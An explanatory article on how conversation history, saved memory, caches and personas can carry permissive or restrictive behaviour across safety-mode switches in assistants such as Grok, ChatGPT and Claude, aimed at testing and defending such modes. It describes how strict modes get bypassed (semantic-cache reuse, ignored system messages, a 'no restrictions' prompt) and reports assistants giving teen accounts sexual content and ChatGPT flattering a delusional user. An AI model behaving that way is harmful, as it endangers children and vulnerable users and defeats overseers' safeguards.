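# Leakage of Conversation State Across Safety Mode Switches in AI Assistants

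## What a mode switch is and what counts as leakage

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Grok apply different content rules to different users. A teenager's account has stricter rules than an adult's, a children's setting blocks material that the default allows, and a flirtatious companion character may produce dialogue that the standard chatbot in the same app would refuse. A *mode* is the set of content rules in force, and it can come from a user's setting, the type of account, a persona or a decision by the provider. A *mode switch* is any event that should replace one mode with another. *Conversation state* is everything from earlier interaction that can affect the next answer. It leaks when behaviour that belonged to the old mode continues under the new one.

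Suppose a user turns on a permissive setting and spends an evening writing a violent, sexually explicit thriller with an assistant. The next morning, the user turns the setting off and, in the same chat, asks for help with a bedtime story about a lost fox for a six-year-old. If the switch is clean, the assistant writes much the same story as it would have if they had spent the evening on recipes. It can still use the user's name, keep to the short paragraphs the user prefers, and discuss the thriller's plot as far as the stricter rules allow. A leak would be a fox story with some of the thriller's cruelty or innuendo in it. A more obvious leak would be the assistant writing another explicit chapter on request, with the setting off, because the chat already contained eleven.

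### How earlier text reaches the next answer

The core of a chat assistant is a language model, a program that takes in text and continues it one word or part of a word at a time. An ordinary chat does not change the model. Each time the user sends a message, the application builds a new input from the conversation so far, the new message and anything else the provider adds, and the model works from that input. This is how an assistant can refer back to something from ten minutes earlier. It is also how a thriller can affect a fox story, because the thriller's chapters are still in the input when the user requests the story, and models tend to continue in the style of the text before them.

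The system prompt is a block of instructions from the provider or developer that precedes the conversation and is usually hidden from the user. It may hold the assistant's name, the date and the content rules. Turning a setting off may change only a few lines of this prompt, so the model receives a new rule followed by a long record of responses that contradict it. Providers train their models to give the system prompt priority over what follows, but this training produces a strong tendency rather than a guarantee.

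A persona is a character that the instructions tell the model to play. For example, xAI, Musk's AI company, added "companions" to Grok in 2025. One was Ani, a possessive anime girlfriend whose manner followed xAI's own instructions, according to MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns*. A jailbreak is a message, or a series of messages, that gets a model to break its rules. It doesn't create a new mode, because the old rules still apply, so the question after a reset is whether the model starts following them again. Users can also cause milder shifts without a jailbreak. The *Terms of Service* (2026) of xAI, which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), warn that a user's coarse or suggestive wording may draw coarse language, sexual situations or violence in reply.

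Two other features can carry information from one chat to another. Saved memory is a set of notes about the user ("writes crime novels", "has a daughter aged six") that the assistant stores and the application inserts into later chats. With chat-history recall, the application searches old conversations for passages that seem relevant and adds them to the input. If either feature is on, the input may contain information from earlier chats even when the chat window is empty.

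Part of a mode also lies outside the text the model receives. The *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the Youth AI Safety Institute, a testing body within the family-media group Common Sense Media, describes OpenAI's version for users aged 13 to 17 as "a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers, and interface features". It is not a separate app or model. A classifier is a program that sorts text or images into categories, and a provider can use one to block an answer the model has already written. A mode switch therefore has to change several parts at once. If the model's answers still lean towards the thriller after the switch, the leakage may not be visible from outside because a filter blocks those answers.

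### Three switches that clear different things

Changing a setting within a chat replaces the rules but keeps the transcript. Of the ways to switch modes, this one leaves the most earlier material directly in the model's context.

A memory reset deletes the assistant's notes about the user. It amounts to a mode switch if those notes had kept the assistant permissive, for example a note that the user is a novelist who wants nothing toned down. The open chat remains after the reset, and older chats that the assistant can search may remain too.

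A new session begins with an empty transcript, so the thriller is no longer in the input. But saved memory and recall are designed to carry information from one session to the next, and account settings also persist.

Users can easily mistake any one of these steps for all of them. Evidence about one switch is weak evidence about another. A model that keeps producing explicit content after a setting changes in the middle of a long chat may behave well in a new chat, where the earlier transcript is gone.

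### Residue and missing rules

Permissive residue is behaviour from a looser mode that continues after a switch to a stricter one, as when the assistant writes the twelfth explicit chapter after the switch. Restrictive residue is refusal that continues after the reason for it has gone. For example, an assistant refuses to explain how a burglar in a novel would open a window, and still won't discuss window catches when the user starts a new chat about draughts.

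From the outside, a coverage failure looks like a leak, but it happens because the strict mode never applied to some feature or account. For example, a children's setting might govern the text chat but not the image generator. The Youth AI Safety Institute found a real case in ChatGPT, where accounts that its testers had registered as adult never moved to the teen version, even after the testers gave their age as 13. This was not leakage, because the teen rules were never in force. A provider can fix residue by clearing or isolating old state, but that won't help an account the strict mode doesn't cover.

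A mode can also weaken during a long conversation without any switch. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Grok and @grok on X*, based on tests in January 2026, reports this in Grok's companion for teenagers. Such drift is a weakness of the mode itself, but it becomes leakage if the loosened behaviour continues after a later reset, a new session or a change of rules.

### The carryover effect

A single bad answer after a switch does not show which of these things happened. The quantity that does bear on it is a difference between two rates:

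carryover effect = P(rule-breaking answer | permissive history, strict mode now) − P(rule-breaking answer | neutral history, strict mode now)

P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given". Both terms concern the same strict mode and the same requests, and differ only in the conversation history. One history is the thriller, and the other is an exchange of similar length that the strict mode would have allowed from the start, such as the recipes.

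The second term is needed because a strict mode can fail regardless of what came before, and such failures are not leakage. Suppose a tester sends 200 requests after a permissive history and 24 of the answers (12%) break the strict rules. If the same requests produce 22 bad answers (11%) after the recipes, the carryover effect is one percentage point. That is too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size, so the finding is that the strict mode is poor. If the requests produce only 2 bad answers (1%) after the recipes, the effect is 11 points, and the history accounts for nearly all of the failures.

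A carryover effect of zero therefore does not show that a mode is safe. A mode that does nothing also scores zero, since both rates are equally bad. The formula also misses restrictive residue, because a needless refusal breaks no content rule. To catch it, a tester has to count refusals of permitted requests after a history of refusals and after a neutral history, then do the same subtraction.

The strict mode must be on in both conditions, which testers need to check when they use live products. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran its test battery on ChatGPT in July and early August 2026, before the teen version existed. OpenAI then introduced the new features to accounts gradually, so the testers confirmed that theirs had them before repeating the same prompts. This careful design shows what the mode does, because the Institute changed the mode and kept the prompts and the kind of account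 the same. Testing for carryover instead requires changing the conversation history while the mode stays the same.

### The modes now on offer

Grok has the widest range of modes. The Youth AI Safety Institute found a default chat, a Kids Mode, two children's voice modes ("Kids Story Time" and "Kids Trivia Game"), and conspiracy, unhinged, argumentative, romantic, sexy and therapist modes. Grok also has companions, including Ani, which steers chats towards sexual content and which the Institute lists as 18+. Protect Young Eyes, a site that reviews apps for parents, also names Mika, Valentine and Rudi, a red panda with a Good Rudi version and a Bad Rudi version for adults. Users who reported an age under 18 in the app got the default chat, the two children's voice modes and Good Rudi. The website did not ask for an age and offered everything.

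Grok's Kids Mode is a clear example of a switch that a user can flip. According to *Grok safety*, Internet Matters' guide for parents, one toggle in the settings turns it on and a second sets a PIN so that a child cannot turn it off. The phone company Vodafone says the mode applies stronger content filters, and mentions a separate setting that blurs mature images. The Institute found harmful content with Kids Mode enabled.

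Grok users can switch modes without changing a setting. They can also reach Grok by tagging its account on X, Musk's social network, where the Institute found looser content rules than in the app. SpaceXSI's terms do not cover Grok on X, but they allow the company to import a person's Grok conversations from X when that person logs in to its own service with an X account. Conversations held under the looser rules can therefore end up stored on the stricter service. The terms do not specify whether those conversations then influence answers in the app.

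The amount of conversation history from permissive modes is probably large. Bell (2026), in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*, relayed a report that "NSFW" (sexual or otherwise adult) uses make up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. A minority of heavy users could account for most of that traffic, and the figure doesn't show how often users later switch to a stricter mode. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reported in November that two state attorneys general are suing Musk's companies over Grok's sexualized images. Their complaint is about what a mode allowed, not whether anything from it persisted after the mode ended.

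ChatGPT mainly divides users by age. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced the teen version on 18 August. OpenAI places users in it automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17, or if its system estimates that they are under 18. Extra safeguards cover self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities, and explicit sexual or graphic content. The chatbot is also not supposed to use romantic language or imply that it has feelings. Under OpenAI's published guidance for under-18s, the model should not take part in first-person sexual or violent roleplay, even if it is not graphic. This rule would make a sharp test of leakage. A "Reduce sensitive content" setting is on by default, and teenagers cannot turn it off.

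OpenAI does not verify users' ages (ABC News, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*, 2026). It estimates them from account age, hours of activity, usage patterns, stated age and conversation topics. Earlier chats therefore help determine which mode applies, before any question of leakage arises. The mode can also switch without the user requesting it. A 15-year-old whom the system took for an adult in spring could be moved to the teen version in autumn, with months of chats and saved notes from the adult version. OpenAI did not specify in its announcement what happens to that material.

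In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT that would allow sexually explicit conversations. OpenAI planned it for December, postponed it to the first quarter of 2026, and shelved it in March with no new date, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which drew on reporting by the Financial Times. Advisers feared unhealthy emotional attachment, and some investors thought the profit too small for the risk. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and when engineers used data that included it, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. If that account is right, an adult mode needed more than a change to the system prompt, and a strict mode on the same model would have had more content to block.

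Age estimation was the other obstacle. The Next Web reported an error rate of about 10% in internal tests, and Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* gave it as "exceeding 10%". Both figures predate the teen version by months, and neither report separated teenagers taken for adults from adults taken for teenagers. The first error is a coverage failure, while the second leads to refusals that look like restrictive residue but are caused by a wrong label on the account, not an earlier refusal.

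In early September 2026, ChatGPT's adult mode still had no launch date, and Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that requests for erotic content were still subject to ChatGPT's existing limits. The thriller writer's switch can therefore be tested literally on Grok but not on ChatGPT, where the less restricted side of a comparison has to come from the ordinary adult default, a persona or a jailbreak.

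## Where an assistant keeps state, and what clears it

An ordinary chat doesn't change the model, so a persona or jailbreak that outlasts a mode switch must persist outside the model, in text that the application resends, in stored data used to build that text, or in a flag that sets which rules and model to use. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless", so the developer either resends the earlier messages each time or has OpenAI reload them.

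Conversations can affect a model's weights, the numbers that training sets, by one slow route. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves a setting for this on. That could change a later model for everyone, but it would not bring back one user's villain the next morning.

### How one request comes together

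Suppose the thriller writer has turned the permissive setting off and asks, in the same chat, for the story about the lost fox. The application then puts together something like the following. Providers don't publish the full layout of their consumer apps, so the order is partly a guess.

1. The provider's system prompt, with the assistant's name and general rules.
2. The mode instruction, which now rules out explicit sex and violence.
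3. Custom instructions, which the user wrote months ago for every chat, such as "never tone anything down".
4. Saved memories, such as "writes crime thrillers" and "has a daughter aged six".
5. Passages from older chats that look relevant.
6. The transcript of the current chat with its eleven chapters, or a summary of it.
7. The new message about the fox.

The setting changed only the second item. Apart from the new message, the rest is as it was the evening before.

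A model can take in only a limited amount of text per request, called its context window, so a very long chat has to be shortened to fit. Compaction does this by replacing older exchanges with a summary, which can record what happened but omit a rule.

Classifiers also check the request, and the result can determine which model answers. Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, runs such checks on every request to its Fable models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. When that happens, the application usually passes the request to a less capable model, Opus, and the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. The block may recur after the switch because the request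 that caused it is still in the transcript, so Anthropic advises editing the earlier message.

This is a documented path for restrictive residue, in which a filter rereads old text and reaches the same result. Anthropic's checks cover hacking, biology and AI model development, so the fox story would not trigger them. But any content filter that reads the whole transcript could flag old text again after the user has moved on to something harmless.

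### Memory and its several off switches

Custom instructions, saved memories and recalled chats all persist after the conversation ends, and clearing one may not clear the others. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat may not delete a saved memory that came from it, and deleting the memory leaves the chat in place. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a fact to delete both, along with any file or connected app that contains it. Deletion can take time to reach every system, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

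Turning memory off is weaker than deleting it. The old chats stay, and if the user turns memory on again, ChatGPT may form new memories from them. The thriller writer could turn memory back on after a week and find that the assistant has saved the preference for gore again. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces references to a fact without deleting its source. The user also can't confirm a clean reset from the memory summary, which omits some details, or from the list of sources under an answer, which may not include everything that shaped it.

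Deleting a chat with Claude can remove the memory of it or leave it in place, depending on the version. In the current version, Claude saves memories as separate topics during a chat, and they remain if the user deletes that chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The older version, which some Enterprise customers still have, keeps a single synthesis of past chats and updates it within 24 hours of the user deleting one.

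Claude's users can pause memory, which keeps the stored topics but stops their use, or reset it, which deletes them permanently. Searching past chats has a separate switch. Anthropic describes this search as something the user asks for, and it appears as a visible step in the conversation, so it is easier to notice than ChatGPT's automatic recall. Users can also turn memory off for a single chat, but Anthropic notes that Claude can still find that chat when it searches from another one. By default, Claude does not store sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics, though it is unclear whether a liking for explicit fiction counts as one.

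OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that a temporary chat can still draw on existing memories and custom instructions unless the user chooses "Unpersonalized" before the first message. The chat creates no memories while it remains temporary, but if the user saves it, it becomes a regular chat and can influence later ones. Claude's incognito chats stay out of history and memory, although Anthropic retains the text for 30 days by default, according to its *Use incognito chats*. Writing the thriller in either kind of chat would keep it from reaching the next morning's conversation through memory. If the user wrote it in a regular chat and then opened a temporary chat with personalization on, memory could still carry it over.

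A user's age can also determine whether a carrier exists. Google doesn't let users under 18 save information about themselves for its assistant, Gemini (*Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*). Deleting a Gemini chat also removes it from the account's activity record (*Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*). OpenAI lets a parent manage memory controls on a linked teen account. If OpenAI mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult and keeps the notes from that period, the parent may have to find and delete them.

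ChatGPT's memory controls do not cover one form of saved state. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or intended violence. A separate model writes them, OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them in later chats when there is a serious safety concern. Turning memory off does not disable this use of context, and neither does using an unpersonalized temporary chat.

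This is restrictive carryover by design, and it is the best evidence in the providers' own documentation that a note from one chat can change what an assistant will do in another. OpenAI reported that, in tests of difficult cases spanning several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm. It did not give the underlying rates, and it had trained the model to use these notes, so the figures don't apply to a stray memory about crime fiction. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. If a summary described the thriller's murder as a real plan, the assistant could be cautious with the writer in a new chat without explaining why.

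### New rules on top of old answers

A developer can change the rules in the middle of a chat by editing the system prompt at the top or by adding a new instruction further down. Editing takes more computation because Anthropic's servers can reuse their earlier processing only up to the first change and must process everything after that point again. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* therefore recommends adding a system message where the new rule should start. It lists changes of policy, persona and mode among the uses.

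With this method, the model reads the old permissive rule, eleven chapters written under it, the new strict rule and then the request. Anthropic specifies that later system messages take precedence over earlier ones, and system messages over the user's. But the chapters remain as examples of what the new rule forbids, so the outcome depends on the model's training. Editing the top of the prompt instead would make the assistant appear to have broken its strict rule eleven times, and it isn't obvious which conflict is worse.

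The wording and position of a mode-switch message also affect whether it works. Anthropic trains Claude to resist instructions that seem to work against the user, so "ignore what the user said" is less effective than a statement of what has changed. A notice that the user has turned on a children's setting should work better than an order to disregard the thriller. Two of the smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, can treat a system message directly after a tool's output as untrusted text and ignore it. A mode switch placed there might never take effect, which would look like leakage to an outside observer.

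Anthropic's *Build an orchestration mode* shows a complete switch of this kind in code. The mode gives Claude standing permission to hand work to many helper agents without asking, so it concerns permissions more than content. The application sends a full notice when the mode starts, a one-line reminder after every ten user turns while it is on, and a single exit notice when it ends. The earlier notices and everything Claude did under them stay in the conversation. The example can't show whether one exit notice is enough to stop Claude from using helpers, because the user's next message also asks it not to.

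Some systems give no visible sign of whether earlier instructions still apply. When a developer continues a conversation by referring to the previous response, OpenAI carries over the messages but not that response's instructions, according to its *Compact a response*. The German company Aleph Alpha instead stores the instructions and applies them automatically to later turns, according to its *Multi-Turn Conversations*. If a developer tried to end a permissive mode by no longer sending its instruction, the instruction would be gone on OpenAI's service but would still apply on Aleph Alpha's. If a developer sent strict rules once and assumed they would persist, the second turn on OpenAI's service would run without them, which is a coverage failure.

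Whether a new session clears the conversation depends on how the developer built the app. OpenAI lets developers store a conversation as a persistent object and reuse it across sessions and devices, without the 30-day limit that applies by default to single stored responses. If the app reopens that object, the user may see an empty chat window while the model receives the old transcript.

### What a system prompt changes inside the model

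A language model converts text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured how much different system prompts change those numbers. They gave 17 open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the same 100 questions with no system prompt and with each of 20 prompts. For every layer, they calculated a similarity score from 0 (completely different) to 1 (the same structure), and counted the layer as changed if the score fell below 0.95.

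Across the 14 smaller models, persona prompts such as "Shakespearean actor" altered 50.3% of layers on average. Safety prompts altered 7.3%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 4.9% for nearly empty prompts. The gap was also large in the bigger models. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1, for example, personas altered 81.5% of layers and safety prompts 9.1%. A simple classifier could tell the type of system prompt from any layer with more than 85% accuracy, so the safety instruction did reach the model but changed little of its processing.

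Usama and Chang conclude that safety prompts work like late filters and that this helps explain why jailbreaks succeed. For mode switches, the worry is that a persona changes much of the model's computation while the rule meant to restrain it changes very little. The evidence supports this only loosely. A refusal may require only a small change near the end of the computation, so a shallow effect can still be reliable. And when the researchers altered layers directly to see which ones drove behaviour, they used coding questions and measured how much of the output looked like code, rather than counting refusals.

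In their most striking result, telling a model "You have no restrictions" altered the layers in almost the same pattern as telling it to be safe, with a correlation of 0.997. But the similarity score measures how much a layer's structure changes, so two prompts can score alike while pushing the model towards opposite answers. The experiment also used one system prompt and one question at a time, so it did not test a long permissive conversation history or a rule that changed halfway through.

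### Models trained to take the mode as an input

Researchers have also tried to make models better at changing modes. In *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024), Jingyu Zhang and colleagues trained models to follow "safety configs", plain-language descriptions of permitted content placed in the system prompt. A game studio and a school could then use the same model with different descriptions. In *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (2025), Jianfeng Si and colleagues replaced the description with a short code. They trained their model to respond in a constructive, unfiltered or refusing style, depending on the code.

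Anthropic's mid-conversation system messages are a commercial feature related to this work. Only certain models support them, starting with Opus 4.8, which suggests that models need specific training to follow them reliably, although Anthropic doesn't give that as the reason.

Training of this kind should make a model give the new rule more weight relative to the old examples, but it doesn't remove those examples. The two research methods teach a model to answer a request under one configuration, which is easier than abandoning another configuration after eleven chapters. A switchable model also keeps the permissive and strict behaviours in the same weights, so it can return to the permissive behaviour if a switch fails.

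### Why one kind of cache matters and another does not

Providers keep caches so that they don't have to repeat work. A key-value cache stores the intermediate numbers that a model computes while reading a text. If a later request begins with exactly the same text, the server reuses those numbers. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, sets out how common systems find a match. They divide the text into blocks of B tokens (the words and parts of words that a model reads) and give each block a key:

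h_0 = H(tokens of block 0)

h_j = H(h_(j−1), tokens of block j)

H is a hash function, which turns its input into a short code. In practice, two different inputs never get the same code. Because every key includes the one before it, a block matches only if all the text up to that point is identical.

Suppose the blocks are 16 tokens long and the mode instruction begins at token 100, inside block 6. If the provider replaces the permissive instruction with a strict one, blocks 0 to 5 still match. Block 6 and every block after it get new keys, including the blocks that hold the unchanged text of the thriller, so the server has to recompute them under the new rule. If the provider instead adds the strict rule at the end, the earlier blocks match and the server reuses them, but recomputing them from the same text would give the same numbers.

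Either way, the thriller affects the fox story because it is in the input. Emptying the cache would slow the answer and change the computation by at most tiny rounding differences. A key-value cache therefore can't carry a persona into a chat whose text doesn't contain it.

This cache can leak information through response times. For a 2,119-token opening, Addagada measured 149.6 milliseconds before the first token of the answer without the cache and 32.8 with it, so a fast response can reveal that someone recently sent the same text. The usual protection adds a secret value, called a salt, for each customer to the first key, which stops customers from sharing entries. Calculating it added about 1.3 microseconds per request. Addagada tested the protection itself only in simulation.

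The larger drawback is the reuse that providers give up. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that commercial services already limit these caches to an organization, workspace or account, and keep entries for about five minutes to 24 hours.

A semantic cache stores finished answers. When a question arrives, the system converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of earlier questions. If the similarity reaches a set threshold, the system returns the stored answer without running the model. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, name Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft Azure and Alibaba's Higress among the platforms that offer such caches. They also explain that two questions can be very similar and still need different answers, because an added condition may barely change the embedding.

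A mode is a condition of this kind. Suppose the threshold is 0.90 and an adult in a permissive mode asks for "a frightening story about a fox in a wood". The model writes something gory, and the cache stores it. A child in a strict mode then asks for "a scary story about a fox in the woods". The two questions have a similarity of 0.96, so the cache returns the gory story without running the model, and the strict instruction has no effect. Adding "children's mode" to the second question might lower the similarity to 0.93, which is still a match.

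Salting doesn't help here either, because it can't make two embeddings less similar, as Addagada points out. The remedy is to divide the cache, which Addagada proposes for separate customers without measuring the overhead. Dividing it by mode would stop the strict mode from searching answers cached in the permissive one. A filter that checks every answer after it leaves the cache would add a second defence.

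Zhang and colleagues tested a defence against false answers planted in a semantic cache. It blocked 82.0% to 98.2% of them while wrongly rejecting 5% of valid matches, and it added only 0.02 to 0.11 milliseconds each time the cache found a match. But this defence looks for surplus text in the stored question, and the adult's question about the fox has none, so it would probably let the gory story through. The help pages for ChatGPT and Claude do not mention a semantic cache, so this path is more a possibility for applications built on the cloud platforms than an established feature of the big assistants.

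### Which step clears which carrier

The table applies mainly to ChatGPT and Claude. "Yes" means the step stops the carrier from affecting the next answer. D marks what a provider documents, and I marks an inference from how the system works. A changed setting means a change to the content rules. The table omits the key-value cache because it adds nothing to the text.

| Carrier | What it holds | Changed setting | New chat | Memory deletion | New account | Documented by |
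|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Earlier messages in the chat | No (D) | Yes (I) | No (D) | Yes (I) | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Compaction summary | A shorter version of the transcript | No (I) | Yes (I) | No (I) | Yes (I) | – |
| Custom instructions | The user's standing directions | No (I) | No (D) | No (I) | Yes (I) | OpenAI |
| Saved memories | Notes about the user | No (I) | No (D) | Yes (D) | Yes (I) | OpenAI, Anthropic |
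| Past chats open to recall | Old conversations | No (I) | No (D) | No (D) | Yes (I) | OpenAI |
| Safety summaries | Notes on serious risks | No (I) | No (D) | No (I) | Unclear | OpenAI |
| Switch to another model after a block | The model now answering | No (I) | Yes (I) | No (I) | Yes (I) | – |
| Account flags | Age estimate, account type | Depends on the flag (I) | No (I) | No (I) | Yes, until the provider sets new ones (I) | – |
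| Semantic cache | Finished answers to similar questions | Only if divided by mode (I) | No (I) | No (I) | Only if divided by customer (I) | – |

Opening a new account clears the most state, but the account may not stay empty. SpaceXSI's terms allow it to import a person's Grok conversations from X at login, and Anthropic has an experimental feature that imports memories from other companies' assistants. The thriller writer's note that nothing should be toned down could therefore carry over from one provider to another.

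Apart from a new account, an unpersonalized temporary chat is the cleanest start that OpenAI documents. It leaves out the transcript, memories and custom instructions, so if the fox story still turned out cruel there, the thriller would be an unlikely cause, and the strict mode itself would be the first thing to check. In a regular chat, the note "writes crime thrillers" can reach the model, but we can't tell from the design how often, if ever, it spoils a bedtime story. To find out, we would have to count the spoiled stories with and without the note.

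## Reported cases in consumer assistants

The cases that have reached newspapers and courts don't include counts of that kind. In some, people changed a setting and saw the assistant carry on as before, while in others they changed nothing and found the same character or fixed idea in the next chat. Several explanations usually fit. The best-known case, which concerns Grok, probably wasn't leakage.

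### One toggle, two companions

In mid-July 2025, xAI added its first two companions to the Grok app, which Apple's App Store listed for ages 12 and up. Ani flirted with users and became more explicit the longer they talked, while Bad Rudi insulted them. The app had a Kids Mode and a "Not Safe for Work" function. According to a TIME article that Inbox.lv reposted, at least one user turned Kids Mode on and "Not Safe for Work" off, and found that Ani was still available while Bad Rudi had become much milder.

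A 14 July post on X, quoted in The Christian Post's *X's history of promoting sexual exploitation leads to doubts about 'kid-friendly' app*, may describe the same experiment. The user wrote that in Kids Mode, Bad Rudi turned into a chipmunk. Ani remained but refused to continue when the user claimed to be underage or asked Ani to be underage. The user added that these limits weren't foolproof. IBTimes UK attributed the finding about Ani to "some users", and The Daily Beast's *Prolific Procreator Elon Musk Announces AI App for Kids* reported that users saw little effect from switching between the two settings. All four outlets relied on users' findings, so their reports may come from only one or two posts.

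Tom's Guide's *I tried Grok's new companion feature* suggests a simpler explanation for Ani's behavior in Kids Mode than old conversations overriding the mode. Rudi had a milder personality that told bedtime stories, whereas xAI had built Ani only to flirt. Kids Mode could therefore replace Bad Rudi with a tamer version, but xAI would have had to remove Ani from the mode, and apparently it didn't. If old conversations had been overriding Kids Mode, Bad Rudi should have kept swearing too, at least for a user who had spent time with both characters.

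Two executives of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), a campaign group, say in *The Danger of Grok's New AI Companions* that Ani's sexual content was available before a user activated "spicy mode". This is another reason to suspect missing rules, because if the permissive setting did not unlock the content, finding the content with that setting off is not evidence that anything persisted.

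Ani kept some state, because the character unlocked new features as a user's relationship level rose. If an adult had reached a high level and the app kept it after the change to Kids Mode, that would have been a leak in addition to the coverage failure. None of the reports mentions anyone checking whether earlier conversations played a part. A tester could easily have created a new account, turned on Kids Mode before the first message and looked for Ani. Finding the character there would have ruled out earlier conversations as the cause.

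xAI did not immediately respond to TIME, and X did not respond to The Christian Post. Musk called the companions "pretty cool" and said he was making Bad Rudi "less scary and more funny", although Bad Rudi was the one that Kids Mode already toned down. A few days later he announced Baby Grok, a separate app for children. A separate app would at least remove the toggle, and it would start without the adult app's conversations unless the two shared accounts or memory.

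### The teen companion that changed voices

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), the Grok assessment from its Youth AI Safety Institute, reports that teenagers in the app were limited to Good Rudi. In long conversations, however, it found that Good Rudi began to answer teen accounts in the voices of the adult companions and with explicit sexual content.

The testers worked from November 2025 to 22 January 2026. They used the iPhone app, the website and the Grok account on X, on free and paid plans, with test accounts for ages 13 to 17. Some app accounts gave a true age and others a false one. The testers tried text, voice, images, video and companions with Kids Mode both on and off, and avoided sophisticated jailbreaks that most teenagers would not know.

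Kids Mode failed without a long build-up. A tester with a 14-year-old's account asked for a joke about obese people, and Grok told one. In another exchange, it made light of sexual assault. The image generator produced sexualized pictures. Robbie Torney, who leads AI assessments at Common Sense Media, said in the group's announcement of the results that "Kids Mode doesn't work" (Common Sense Media, 2026). Torney told Education Week that provocative answers were "a feature, not a bug" of Grok (Klein, 2026, *‘Grok’ Chatbot Is Bad for Kids, Review Finds*). X did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

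In its assessment of Grok, Common Sense Media reports that Good Rudi opened up roleplay features that should appear only with the 18+ companions, and Torney says that Grok's failures "intersect". This is decent evidence that xAI did not keep the adult and teen parts of the app apart. But Common Sense Media doesn't quite claim that the permissive modes weaken the safer ones, and the assessment contains almost no evidence on whether using a permissive mode makes the strict mode looser for that user afterwards. The testers compared Kids Mode on with Kids Mode off, but they did not compare accounts with different histories, and they published no failure rates.

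The Good Rudi result may count slightly against leakage from earlier chats. An account that truthfully gave a teenager's age could not have built up a history with Ani in the app, though it might have done so on the unrestricted website. Two other explanations fit better. The long conversation may have weakened the character's adherence to its rules, as section 1 described. Alternatively, the companions may share software, and the app may have loaded an adult companion's voice and instructions by mistake. Drift in the text is a less complete explanation because the voice also changed, and an app that picks the voice separately would have had to pick the wrong one.

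A tester could separate these possibilities with three groups of new accounts, each used for a two-hour conversation. The first group would talk to Good Rudi about football, the second would steer Good Rudi towards romance, and the third would talk to Ani and then open a fresh chat with Good Rudi. The test would show that Ani's history had carried over to the new chat only if the third group had worse results than short, fresh chats on unused accounts.

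Common Sense Media also tested Google's AI search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode, and gave them its lowest rating in July 2026. According to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026), the testers ran more than 2,600 searches from accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15, with SafeSearch, Google's filter for explicit results, turned on. The features failed all five of the group's tests for severe harm, and users can't turn the AI answers off. SafeSearch may filter the list of links but not the AI answer above it, which would be a coverage failure, or it may filter both badly. Leakage is the least likely explanation because the test didn't involve switching from an adult setting to a child's.

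### Personas that came back

A persona could take over a single conversation long before ChatGPT could recall old chats. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney internally, declared its love for a New York Times columnist during a two-hour conversation. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model and limited each one to five exchanges. This was a sensible remedy when personas persisted mainly through the transcript. Users could still try to re-create Sydney by pasting a description or old dialogue into a new chat, but in that case the user carries the persona over and the provider's reset has worked.

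On 10 April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT refer to all of a user's past conversations. The most closely documented case of a persistent persona comes from the following months. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker with a history of mental instability, believed that people in his town were watching him, and ChatGPT, which he called Bobby, repeatedly agreed. In early August he killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut.

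The Wall Street Journal's *A Troubled Man, His Chatbot and a Murder-Suicide in Old Greenwich* (2025) drew on nearly 23 hours of videos Soelberg posted, many of them showing his chats. One screen capture appears to show his saved memories, including a description of "Bobby Zenith" as a friendly man in a baseball shirt and a backward cap, so ChatGPT seems to have saved the persona. The Journal did not have the whole chat log and could not tell whether Soelberg had also turned on chat-history recall.

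The newspaper inferred that memory kept Bobby "immersed in the same delusional narrative", but the screen capture does not establish this. The note about a cap and a warm smile could explain why the assistant answered to the name Bobby, but not why it agreed that a blinking printer was spying on someone. Soelberg may have repeated his suspicions in every chat, or stayed in a few very long ones. The model he used, GPT-4o, was also known for flattering users and would have agreed with some of his suspicions even with an empty memory.

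Soelberg once asked ChatGPT for a clinical assessment because he wanted an objective third party's view. ChatGPT rated his risk of delusion "near zero". The reports don't establish whether he asked in a new chat, but with memory on, earlier chats might have influenced the answer even in a new one.

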